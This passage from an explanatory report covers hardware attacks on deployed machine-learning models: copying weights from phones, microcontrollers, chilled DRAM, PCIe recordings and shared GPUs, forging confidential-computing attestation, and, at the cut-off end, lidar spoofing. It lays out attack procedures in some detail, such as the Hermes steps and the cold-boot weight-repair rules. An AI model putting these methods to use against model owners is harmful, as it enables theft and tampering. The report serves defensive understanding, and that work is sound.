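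During training, operators can watch for sudden changes in the loss. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults while training language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. It detected harmful errors from warning signs in the model's updates, then repeated the latest training step to limit the damage. *TrainSDC* found that some errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting harm, so a large jump in the loss is not always the worst sign.

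Much of this monitoring would miss a deliberate attack on a finished model, because there is no training loss to watch. Fleet operators also test for faulty chips by running calculations with known results. A card under a Rowhammer attack can pass such a test because it still does arithmetic correctly, even though the model's weights are corrupted. A checksum on stored weights will not detect a faulty multiplier.

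Methods that check the model's results can catch both accidental corruption and attacks. LM-Fix treats the two alike, although it can miss a fault that appears and disappears between tests. Repeating each request on a second card with its own copy of the weights would reveal most errors that affect only one card, but not an attack that changed both copies in the same way.

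## How can a model be copied from the hardware that holds it?

An attacker can copy a model by reading its weights in any one of the places they pass through in normal use: permanent storage, the host's memory, the link to the accelerator, or the accelerator's own memory. Checksums and hashes, which can detect changes to a model, cannot detect copying because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Storage in phones and small devices

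Phones and other small devices keep their models in flash memory, which holds data without power. On a phone, a thief rarely has to touch the chip, because the model usually comes inside an app that anyone can download and unpack. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) surveyed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American stores and found that 41% of those containing models left them unprotected. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share ranged from 34% to 76% across individual stores, and that one model appeared in more than 80 apps.

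Samsung and Apple offer developers tools to encrypt their models, but the phone still needs the key, and some developers have shipped it inside the app. Even if the key is well hidden, the app must decrypt the model to use it. Nayan and colleagues describe a tool that copies the decrypted model from the phone's memory, and it worked even on a model with three layers of encryption. This takes effort for each app, so it suits a thief who wants one particular model. The thief may also have to work out what input the model takes and what its outputs mean.

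Language models on phones have the same weakness. *TZ-LLM* (2025) considers attackers who read the weights directly from flash or memory, or who use a peripheral device to fetch them by direct memory access (DMA).

A microcontroller, the small processor in a sensor or household appliance, often stores its model in built-in flash with the rest of its firmware. Engineers load and test firmware through debugging ports, and someone holding the device can use the same ports to read it out, as *TinyML Security* (2024) describes. Many manufacturers therefore include a read-out lock. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) tested such locks on replacement and counterfeit versions of a popular microcontroller. The locks blocked direct reads on every chip, but the researchers found that every chip also had weaknesses that exposed the entire firmware. Copying the flash took no more than a minute on one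 chip and ten minutes on another.

If a network is too big for the microcontroller, the device can keep part of it on a removable memory card. A thief can then read the card or tap the wires leading to it. *Enabling Large Neural Networks on Tiny Microcontrollers with Swapping* (2021) recommends encrypting the part kept on the card. On a microcontroller with built-in encryption circuits, encryption takes about as much computation as the network's lightest layers, or less.

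### Chilled memory

After the device decrypts the model, the weights are in DRAM. DRAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off, because the charge in each cell takes time to leak away, and cold slows the leak. In a cold boot attack, the attacker chills the memory of a running machine, cuts the power and reads the memory before the data fades, either by restarting the machine with different software or by moving the chips to another machine. A password does not prevent this, because the operating system that would check it is no longer running.

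In *DeepFreeze* (2021), Won, Chatterjee and colleagues carried out the first cold-boot attack on a small device running a neural network. They targeted a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, paired with Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Intel's software can encrypt the stored model, but the Pi has to decrypt it in its own memory before passing it to the stick. The researchers chilled that memory with an air duster, restarted the Pi with their own software and copied the data still in memory. (They call the memory SRAM, but a Pi's main memory is DRAM.) They estimated the attack's cost at under $10, compared with at least $10,000 for the equipment used to recover weights from electromagnetic emissions.

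The researchers recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote on each bit did not help, because the same cells tended to fail each time.

They then had to repair the copy. The Pi stored the network's structure as tagged text, so a damaged tag stood out like a misspelt word. They recovered the structure in every trial, with 100 trials on each of six networks. Errors in the weights are harder to see, because almost any string of 32 bits is a valid number. The researchers relied on the fact that trained weights are seldom very large or very close to zero:

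- If a weight was larger than 5 in size, they halved it until it was within that limit.
- If a weight was smaller than 0.00001 in size, they doubled it until it was above that limit.

This works because an error in the exponent multiplies or divides a weight by a power of two. If the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.3 flips, the weight becomes about 10^38, and repeated halving brings it down to 4.8, which is still wrong but no longer outweighs the rest of the network. The method misses errors in the sign and mantissa bits.

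The direction of the errors probably also helped the copies stay accurate. Bits decayed from 1 to 0 about 30 times as often as from 0 to 1, and when Hong and colleagues flipped single bits, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm. About 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

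A less careful thief would get a worse copy. Won and colleagues repeated the test with the error rates of earlier cold boot attacks, in which 1% of the 1s and 0.1% of the 0s flipped, and some copies lost as much as 70% of their accuracy. They repaired the damaged copies by setting out-of-range weights to zero and training the copies to imitate the original model's answers, which a thief can collect by restarting the device and using it normally. The repairs used 10,000 unlabelled photographs from another collection and reduced the loss to between 3% and 8%.

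Stolen weights were useful even when badly damaged. Using only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the researchers repaired three of the networks to within about 4% to 7% of the original accuracy. When they kept the stolen structure but trained new weights from scratch on the same images, those networks fell short of the original accuracy by 34% to 36%.

Won and colleagues told Intel about the attack in March 2021. Intel recommended running the model in a secure hardware enclave, which many cheap host computers lack. Clearing the memory at every startup would stop this version of the attack, but not a thief who can move the chips to another machine.

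### Recording the link to the graphics card

A graphics card usually receives its model over PCIe, the standard high-speed link between a computer's processor and its plug-in cards. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, considered a company that sells a secret model inside a locked computer. Even if the seller has secured the host and the card, the customer can physically access the link between them. The researchers inserted a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging such links, and recorded the traffic while the model classified a single image.

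Interpreting the recording was the hard part. It contained millions of packets, many of them out of order, and only 1% to 2% were useful. NVIDIA does not publish the format of its commands either, so the researchers had to work it out. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run known models on the same type of card beforehand, and note which of the card's small programs handles each type of layer.
2. Record the victim's traffic and put the packets back in order.
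3. Separate the commands that move data from the commands that start a calculation.
4. Identify each layer from the program that its command starts, and read the layer's dimensions from the settings sent with it.
5. Trace each calculation back to the data it uses, and copy out the weights.

The dimensions also show where a block of weights ends, which some of the transfers do not state. A convolution layer with filters of width w and height h, c_in inputs and c_out outputs has

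w × h × c_in × c_out weights and c_out biases

With 3 × 3 filters, 64 inputs and 128 outputs, that makes 73,728 weights and 128 biases.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three image classifiers and three NVIDIA cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They compared each copy with its original on 10,000 images.

| Network | Weights and biases | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy, all three cards | Time to rebuild |
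|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten-digit reader | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

The copies had the same weights as the originals, and their structures differed only in ways that don't affect the answers. For example, they lacked dropout layers, which are active only during training.

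The recorder's memory limits the attack. The researchers' analyser could hold 4 gigabytes in each direction, and a 500-megabyte version of VGG16 produced slightly too much traffic for it, because the card and the link add a lot of other data. They suggested an analyser with 64 gigabytes or combining several partial recordings. A 140-gigabyte language model would overflow the larger analyser too. Language-model servers also send the weights over the link only once, when they start, so a thief would have to be recording then or force a restart.

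Other researchers have done little to test Hermes. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that exploit communication inside a device or its side effects. Only three had public code, and Hermes was not one of them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, wanted to test a defence against Hermes but lacked the recording hardware. They logged the transfers in software, replayed them as simulated PCIe traffic, and rebuilt a two-category classifier without loss. Encrypting the link would hide the weights from a recorder, but the cards that Zhu and colleagues attacked could not encrypt it.

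### Data left behind on a shared card

A co-tenant needs no instruments to read another program's data if the GPU leaves that data in memory. Each group of arithmetic units in a GPU has a small, fast scratch area, called local memory, for numbers it will soon reuse. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what was left without special permissions.

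On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, Sorensen and Khlaaf could read about 5.5 megabytes at a time, or 181 megabytes over one query to a language model with seven billion weights. Roughly 80 megabytes of this was weights. That was too little to copy the model, whose final layer alone had 128 megabytes of weights. But they judged that the fragments were enough to identify which public model the victim was running, and an attacker could then download it.

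They used the leak to read another user's answers. A language model chooses each token by multiplying a short list of numbers by the final layer's weights. That list took up only 4 kilobytes and fitted into local memory, so they could copy all of it. They then multiplied it by the public model's final-layer weights to get the victim's next token. Repeating this for each token reproduced the conversation, apart from some repeated, missing or wrong words.

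Sorensen and Khlaaf made this demonstration easier by replacing the victim software's code for that multiplication with a version that used local memory in a more standard way. They believe a more complicated attack would work on the original code. The method also requires the model to be public, because the attacker needs its weights to finish the calculation.

NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and the researchers saw no leak on the Intel devices they tested. Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm released a firmware update for some devices. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that stops programs from running on the card at the same time and clears leftover data between them. AMD began releasing this mode in May 2024, with some consumer cards scheduled for October 2025. It is off by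 default, and AMD expects it to slow shared cards, so some operators may have left it off.

In February 2025 AMD disclosed a similar flaw in its Linux drivers. This one could expose much more of a model because it affected the card's main memory, which normally holds the weights. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* does not describe an attack on a model, and the company does not believe the flaw affects products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing. Linux has included a fix since version 6.10.

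### Language-model servers

A deployed language model stays unchanged in the cards' memory for long periods, which gives an attacker plenty of time to copy it. Jain and colleagues tested how much of a model they could rebuild from a raw copy of that memory. They obtained the copy with an earlier attack called TunnelS, in which a machine that plays no part in running the model uses a modified driver to read the card's memory over PCIe while the link is idle. The attacker would need extensive control over hardware connected to the victim's server, which a dishonest employee of the cloud provider might have. A co-tenant could reach the same data by altering page tables, as Lin and colleagues did with Rowhammer.

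Copying 48 gigabytes took about 45 seconds, but the thief must then reassemble the model from the raw copy. The card divides its memory into pages, here 2 megabytes each, and the thief has no table showing which page holds which part of which layer. Standard serving software makes reassembly easier because it places most of the weights in long unbroken runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, 91% of the address ranges corresponded to neighbouring pages in physical memory.

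The researchers joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the model gave an answer they knew to be correct. They could rebuild models of up to 11 gigabytes, made of 16 Llama layers, in about eight hours. They assumed that the thief already knew the model's structure and had at least one input with its correct output. Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly small model, but at 16 bits per weight it would take up about 16 gigabytes, more than they rebuilt. The tests used L40S cards, which have GDDR6 memory, although the paper calls it HBM.

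Jain and colleagues' defence, CloakLM, scatters the pages at random. Even a 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which have 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) possible orders, and the researchers could not rebuild a model of that size in the time available. Scattering took about 1.5 seconds per card and did not measurably slow the model's answers. CloakLM also fills idle time on the link with dummy traffic. This raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes to just over eight minutes, which would hardly deter a patient thief.

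The scattered pages are less safe than the number of possible orders suggests, because a thief could use the values stored in them instead of trying every order. If the victim had fine-tuned a public model, for example, most pages might still closely resemble pages of the original, and a thief could probably match them one by one. Jain and colleagues did not report a test of this, and they describe their aim as making theft harder, not impossible.

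### Models spread over many cards

A 140-gigabyte model does not fit on a card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator has to divide it across several cards. If each card holds several complete layers, a thief who copies one card gets those layers but would have to train replacements for the rest of the network. If the operator instead splits every layer across eight cards, a thief who copies one card gets an eighth of each layer and cannot run any of them.

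To copy a model divided across several cards, a thief has to read every card, or record every link during loading, and then work out how the parts fit together. Jain and colleagues point out that the thief can collect the parts over time and combine them, because the weights do not change. Dividing a model protects it much better against a co-tenant who can reach one card than against an administrator who can reach them all.

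A remote thief must also send the weights out of the data centre without anyone noticing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests separating the servers that hold a language model from those that send voice or images to users, so that the language model's servers need only enough outgoing capacity for its output. At one megabyte per second, sending 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 39 hours, though a thief can shorten this by compressing them first.

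A model's size gives it little protection if only a small part of it is secret. Many developers adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 LoRA correction to it consists of two thin matrices with about 131,000 weights in total (2 × 4,096 × 16), less than 1% as many. *Kraken* (2026), a study of side-channel attacks, notes that a thief can download the public part and has to steal only the correction.

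### Exact copies and trained substitutes

A thief can also imitate a model without reading its hardware, by sending it many inputs and training a new network on the outputs. Won and colleagues extend an earlier classification to rank copies by how closely they match the original.

| Type of copy | What matches the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The structure and every weight | The copies made by Zhu and colleagues |
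| Functionally equivalent | The answer to every possible input | The same network with its neurons in a different order |
| High-fidelity | Nearly all answers on a given kind of input, including the mistakes | The best copies made by Won and colleagues |
| Task-accurate | The overall accuracy | Many substitutes trained on answers |

A copy that is accurate at its task can still behave quite differently from the original. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of images if they make mistakes on different ones. This difference matters to an attacker who wants to use the copy to find adversarial examples that also fool the original. Won and colleagues tested how often such examples carried over between a small original network and its copy. At the low error rate of their own attack, 97.7% of the examples carried over. At the higher error rate, with retraining on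 the original's answers, between 82% and 89% carried over.

An exact copy of a secret model also lets an attacker run progressive bit search to find the bits that would ruin the original. A substitute trained on the model's answers works poorly for this. Its weights normally differ even if its structure is the same, so the bits that would ruin it are unlikely to be the ones that would ruin the original.

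Substitutes are easier to obtain because they require only an ordinary user's access. Nayan and colleagues describe one method that reached up to 93.6% accuracy without knowledge of the original's training data, although most of the work they review imitates image classifiers on standard test datasets. Owners can look for unusual patterns in the questions users send or slightly alter the model's answers. One such defence cut the accuracy of substitutes by up to 65% while lowering the protected model's accuracy by only 1% to 2%. These measures do not stop a thief who reads the weights from memory.

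## Do encrypted memory and attestation protect a model?

In many of the thefts in the previous section, attackers copied a model's weights after the device had decrypted them for use. Confidential computing aims to keep the weights readable only inside the chips that process them. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a program's data to protect it even from the machine's owner. It also relies on attestation, a signed statement from a chip identifying the chip and the software it is running.

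Encrypted memory and attestation together let a company, in principle, run a secret model on a rented server without trusting its operators. The slowdown is now usually small. But in October 2025 researchers showed that an operator with less than $1,000 of equipment can fake the attestation, and several attacks published in 2026 need no equipment.

### How the weights reach the card

A confidential AI server has two protected parts, the central processor and the graphics card. The processor uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines, can start and stop the confidential one but is not supposed to be able to read its contents. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for its graphics cards with the H100, and it works only alongside a processor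 that can run confidential virtual machines.

NVIDIA publishes few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from experiments, patents and driver code. Their account and two by NVIDIA, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, give roughly this sequence:

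1. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine, encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and records hashes of the software it loads.
2. The graphics card starts and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The card's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the card. From this secret they derive the keys that encrypt the data they exchange.
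4. The processor and the card each sign a report on their identity, settings and software. The card's signing key depends on a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture.
5. The model's owner, or a service acting for the owner, checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and compares the hashes with a list of known-good values.
6. If everything matches, the owner sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model.
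7. The virtual machine decrypts the model, encrypts it again for the card, and places it in shared memory, from which the card fetches it.
8. The card checks and decrypts the weights and stores them in a region of its memory that the host cannot read.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the owner approves serving software with a flaw that leaks weights, every attestation report will be correct, but the weights will still leak.

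Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 blocks access from its host. They read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally controls the card. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, exposing 1,042 fields whose purpose NVIDIA does not document. They also found that the driver and the card leave some control data unencrypted, including the markers that show which command comes next. An attacker on the host might use these to repeat, reorder or skip commands. They found no exposed weights or prompts, but they could not check fully because the NVIDIA software that moves this data is closed-source.

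### What the cards encrypt, and how much it slows them

NVIDIA's white paper and its August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA (2025) covers the workstation-class card) describe different protection for different cards.

| Card | Link to the host | Links between cards | The card's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | NVIDIA does not list encryption |
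| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | One card per virtual machine | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell data-centre cards encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100 encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, but Nertney and Mandakolathur mention encryption only for the links. Until NVIDIA documents memory encryption, a model's owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted there.

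That risk is limited because an attacker would have to open the package that holds the processor and its memory. Gu and colleagues judge that this would probably destroy the chip. The wires to the RTX PRO 6000's separate memory chips are easier to reach.

Encrypting the link defeats the Hermes attack, which rebuilt models from unencrypted traffic, but it also slows the link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a drop from 51.6 gigabytes per second to between 3.5 and about 10. A 140-gigabyte model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three, but the server loads it only once.

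Delays while the model is running matter more. Each command the host sends to the card takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test of a model with nine billion weights, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.51 milliseconds, making it 50% longer. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands and by copying finished tokens back to the host while the card works on the next ones.

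| Workload | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | One B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | One B200 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), answers of 2,048 tokens | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| The same, answers of 256 tokens | Eight B200s | 14.4% |
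| Qwen3.5-397B, NVIDIA's test | B300 system | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights | Eight B200s | 13%, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |

When several cards share a model, they also lose time encrypting the data they send each other, mostly while they process the prompt, so the slowdown is proportionally largest for short answers. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is near the better end of its own results. The company has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but Asad and Grunseid got similar figures by running the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. A 35% slowdown is probably caused by a software problem.

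### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Encryption provides secrecy, so an attacker who reads the memory learns nothing useful. An owner also needs integrity, so that nobody can change the data unnoticed, and freshness, so that the processor always gets the latest version.

Memory encryption alone prevents an attacker from aiming a bit flip, but it makes the flip more likely to ruin the model. Server processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and flipping one bit of an encrypted block turns the whole block into random data when the processor decrypts it. In a BF16 model, this randomizes eight weights. Half of all BF16 values have the top exponent bit set, and most of those values are enormous. The chance that at least one of the eight random weights has that bit set is 1 − (1/2)^8, or 99.6%.

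To provide integrity, the processor can use a secret key to compute a short check value for each block, store it with the block, and recompute it whenever it reads the block. An attacker who changes the data cannot compute the matching value without the key. TDX can store a 28-bit check value.

A check value does not prove freshness, meaning that a block is the latest version written to its address. Suppose a company discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice and loads corrected weights into the same memory. In a replay attack, an attacker who saved the old encrypted blocks and their check values copies both back. The processor will decrypt the old weights and find that every check value matches, because both were once correct for that address. This restores the dangerous model without the attacker reading any weights.

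A counter prevents replays on the link to the graphics card. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the sender and the receiver each count the messages, and the count goes into the encryption of each one. If an attacker resends an old message, the check fails because the receiver's count has moved on.

Memory is harder to protect in this way, because a processor can rewrite any block at any time and would need a separate counter for each. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, the amount a processor usually fetches at once. That many counters would not fit on the chip, so they would have to go into the same exposed memory and would need protection themselves. An early version of Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment for single programs, provided this protection for only 512 megabytes. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped the protection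 from its server processors to support up to a terabyte.

Without a counter, a block's ciphertext (its encrypted form) depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a clinic's program stores patients' test results, each positive or negative, one after another at the same address. Someone watching the memory sees only two different ciphertexts, one for each result. If the watcher is also a patient and knows their own result, they can work out everyone else's.

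The same weakness can reveal a secret signing key. Some signing methods repeatedly look up an entry in a small table, and the secret determines which entry comes next. An observer who recognises the ciphertext of each entry can follow the lookups and reconstruct the secret.

It is much less useful for reading a model's weights directly. A 16-byte block of eight weights has more than 10^38 possible contents, too many to list all their ciphertexts, and the weights do not change while the model runs. Intermediate results, which do change, may reveal more. But for a model's owner, the main danger is that someone steals the keys that sign attestation reports.

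### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Redirects addresses | Records traffic | Records traffic |
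| What the researchers obtained | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | The key that signs SGX attestation | The Intel key behind both SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| Effect on attestation of graphics cards | Weakens the AMD processors some servers rely on | No direct effect, because the cards need TDX or SEV-SNP | The researchers passed it without protecting the workload |

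Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Leuven team's earlier attack, BadRAM, gave processors false information about the layout of their memory, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven. The new device behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks. It then misdirects some memory requests, as The Hacker News (2025) describes. This lets an attacker replay old data or reach memory that SGX should protect.

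WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without changing it, so check values in memory would not have helped. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team bought its parts second-hand, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting an attestation key took no more than 45 minutes. Anyone with that key can pass off an ordinary computer as genuine SGX hardware.

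Both attacks applied to an older generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory. The WireTap group then extended its method to DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated second-hand recorder. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already does.

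The researchers attacked machines that had all of Intel's updates and full trusted status. Each of these processors has an Intel-certified key that authenticates every attestation report the processor produces. After extracting one of these keys, the researchers could sign a false report about any software on any computer.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that a genuine report from an NVIDIA graphics card shows that the card is real and in confidential mode, but does not tie it to a particular virtual machine. The researchers therefore did not need to break the card. They presented a report from a card in a different computer, together with their forged Intel report. A programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model then passed the checks while running with no protection.

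They did not steal a secret model, but a dishonest operator could with the same method. The owner's software would find two valid reports and send the decryption key to a machine where the operator can read everything. The operator needs to extract a key from only one processor, which doesn't have to be in the server that runs the model. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after it learns of the theft.

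### Should the protection cover the operator?

Intel and AMD both say that their technology's guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) stresses that WireTap and Battering RAM assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. On this view, the customer must choose a provider that guards its buildings.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues similarly point out that many applications use the technology so that customers do not have to trust the operator, and that in some blockchain networks anyone can add a server at any location if it passes attestation.

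NVIDIA's position is harder to defend. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks" from scope and aim to stop interposers on memory and on the link to the card from leaking data. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the server's main memory, and neither company promises to protect it against interposers. The TEE.fail team had begun notifying the companies by the time the white paper appeared. According to CyberInsider, it notified them between April and August 2025.

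How much the exclusion matters depends on who holds the server. In a well-guarded data centre, an attacker needs time alone with the machine and control of its operating system, which few employees have. But some companies want to place a secret model on a customer's premises or with a small hosting firm they barely know. In those cases, the operator is the likely thief and can take as long as necessary.

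One response is to check where a server is as well as what it runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people confuse proof of what software is running with proof of who has physical control of the machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only servers in known clouds or, more strictly, only listed processors in secure buildings. Rezabek (2026) examines how a machine could prove which cloud holds it. In that design, the customer still has to trust the provider to guard the hardware and issue honest certificates, but doesn't have to trust it to keep its own software away from the data. This is reasonable with a large provider, but it gives up the original hope of not having to trust the operator.

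### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Several attacks on AMD processors in 2026 needed only control of the server's software. This is a more serious failure, because the technology is explicitly supposed to protect against an attacker with that control.

- *StackWarp*, from January, changes the stack pointer of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. That number tells the program where to find its working data, so the attacker can make it misbehave. *StackWarp* (2026) describes this as a complete break of integrity.
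- *Fabricked* misconfigures the connections between parts of the processor while the server starts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, could then read and write the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware.
- *Staleus* makes AMD's security processor and its main cores see different versions of the same memory. As *Staleus* (2026) reports, a malicious hypervisor can then read and write inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

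These attacks threaten a model without touching the graphics card, because the virtual machine receives the model's key, handles the decrypted weights before the card does, and controls the card afterwards.

AMD can fix flaws of this type with new firmware, but the fixes take time to reach customers. Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, require control of the hypervisor. AMD's first fixes for them are dated 12 August 2026, and it planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior (The Hacker News, 2026). Server makers still have to pass these updates on, so some servers are probably still vulnerable. A model's owner can refuse to send a key to a machine with old firmware, provided the attacker cannot also forge the firmware version in the attestation report.

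Interposer attacks are harder to fix. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported another attack, DDRop, that breaks both TDX and SEV-SNP.

Intel (2026) describes a service that verifies a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA cards in a single procedure. This should make it harder to combine reports from different computers, but it does not by itself help if the attacker can forge the processor's report.

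On newer hardware, a standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine exchange data with a card directly over an encrypted link. Blackwell data-centre cards support it, but only with a compatible processor, and Asad and Grunseid could not yet use it on their system. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack, which *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as 72 graphics processors, 36 central processors and the links between them. That would suit models too large for eight cards, but a larger protected area does not by itself prevent replays or repeated ciphertexts in main memory.

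### Which attackers does it stop?

Confidential computing works best against people who have some access to a server but cannot tamper with its memory modules.

| Attacker | Does it stop them? |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Yes, if the processor's firmware is up to date. The customer has the whole card, so no one else can hammer its memory. |
| An administrator, or an intruder who controls the host | Yes, apart from flaws such as *Fabricked* that the operator has not yet fixed |
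| Someone who records the link to the card | Yes, for the weights and other bulk data |
| A thief who chills and removes the host's memory | Yes. The thief gets only ciphertext. |
| An operator who installs an interposer | No |
| A laboratory that opens the card's package | No, but the work is difficult and may destroy the card |
| A user who trains a substitute on the model's answers | No |
| An operator who wants to shut the model down | No. The operator can always cut the power. |

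The cards also block the server's management processor from customers' data and give it only basic information about the cards' health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

The choice of provider therefore still matters to the owner of a valuable model. In a guarded data centre with current firmware, encrypted memory and attestation remove most of an administrator's power to copy or alter the weights, and reduce speed by a few per cent. If the owner ships the same server to someone who wants to steal the model, a valid attestation report is not good evidence that the weights are safe.

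## How can lidar and radar be made to report false objects?

Lidar and radar both send out a signal and wait for its echo, so an attacker can fake an object by sending a false echo. Researchers have done this to sensors on moving cars, and have also made a pedestrian disappear from a car's lidar data. Newer lidars resist fake objects much better than older ones, but attackers can still hide real objects from many of them. Encryption and attestation don't prevent these attacks, because they protect data inside a computer and the sensor data are already false when they arrive.

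### From a pulse of light to a detected car

A lidar fires short pulses of infrared laser light in many directions and times their reflections. The light travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × time / 2

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a false pulse reaches the sensor 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point about 15 metres away in the direction it was aiming, because light could travel there and back in that time. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds earlier moves the point 1.5 metres closer. The false pulse must also be stronger than the real reflection, or the lidar will record the real one.

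An attacker who returns each pulse as soon as they receive it cannot create a point closer to the lidar than their own device, because the returned pulse arrives no sooner than a reflection off the device would. To fake a nearer object, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire. This was possible with the Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar used in most early experiments, because it fires its 16 lasers in a fixed order at fixed intervals.

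A false point does nothing by itself, because the car's software reacts to objects, not points. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied how Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, turns points into objects:

1. Discard points that a map places off the road.
2. Divide the surrounding area into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, and summarise the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as how many there are and their average height.
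3. Use a neural network to estimate the probability that each cell is part of an obstacle.
4. Join the cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters, and drop the clusters with low confidence.
5. Draw a box around each remaining cluster and track it from scan to scan.

The attacker therefore needs points that push a group of neighbouring cells over the threshold. Cao and colleagues could reliably add about 60 false points to the scans of a stationary VLP-16 lidar indoors, whereas a real car just ahead produces about 2,000. They then added such points to scans that Apollo's developers had recorded on Californian roads. They tried 100 directions and 100 random shapes, and Apollo never detected an obstacle.

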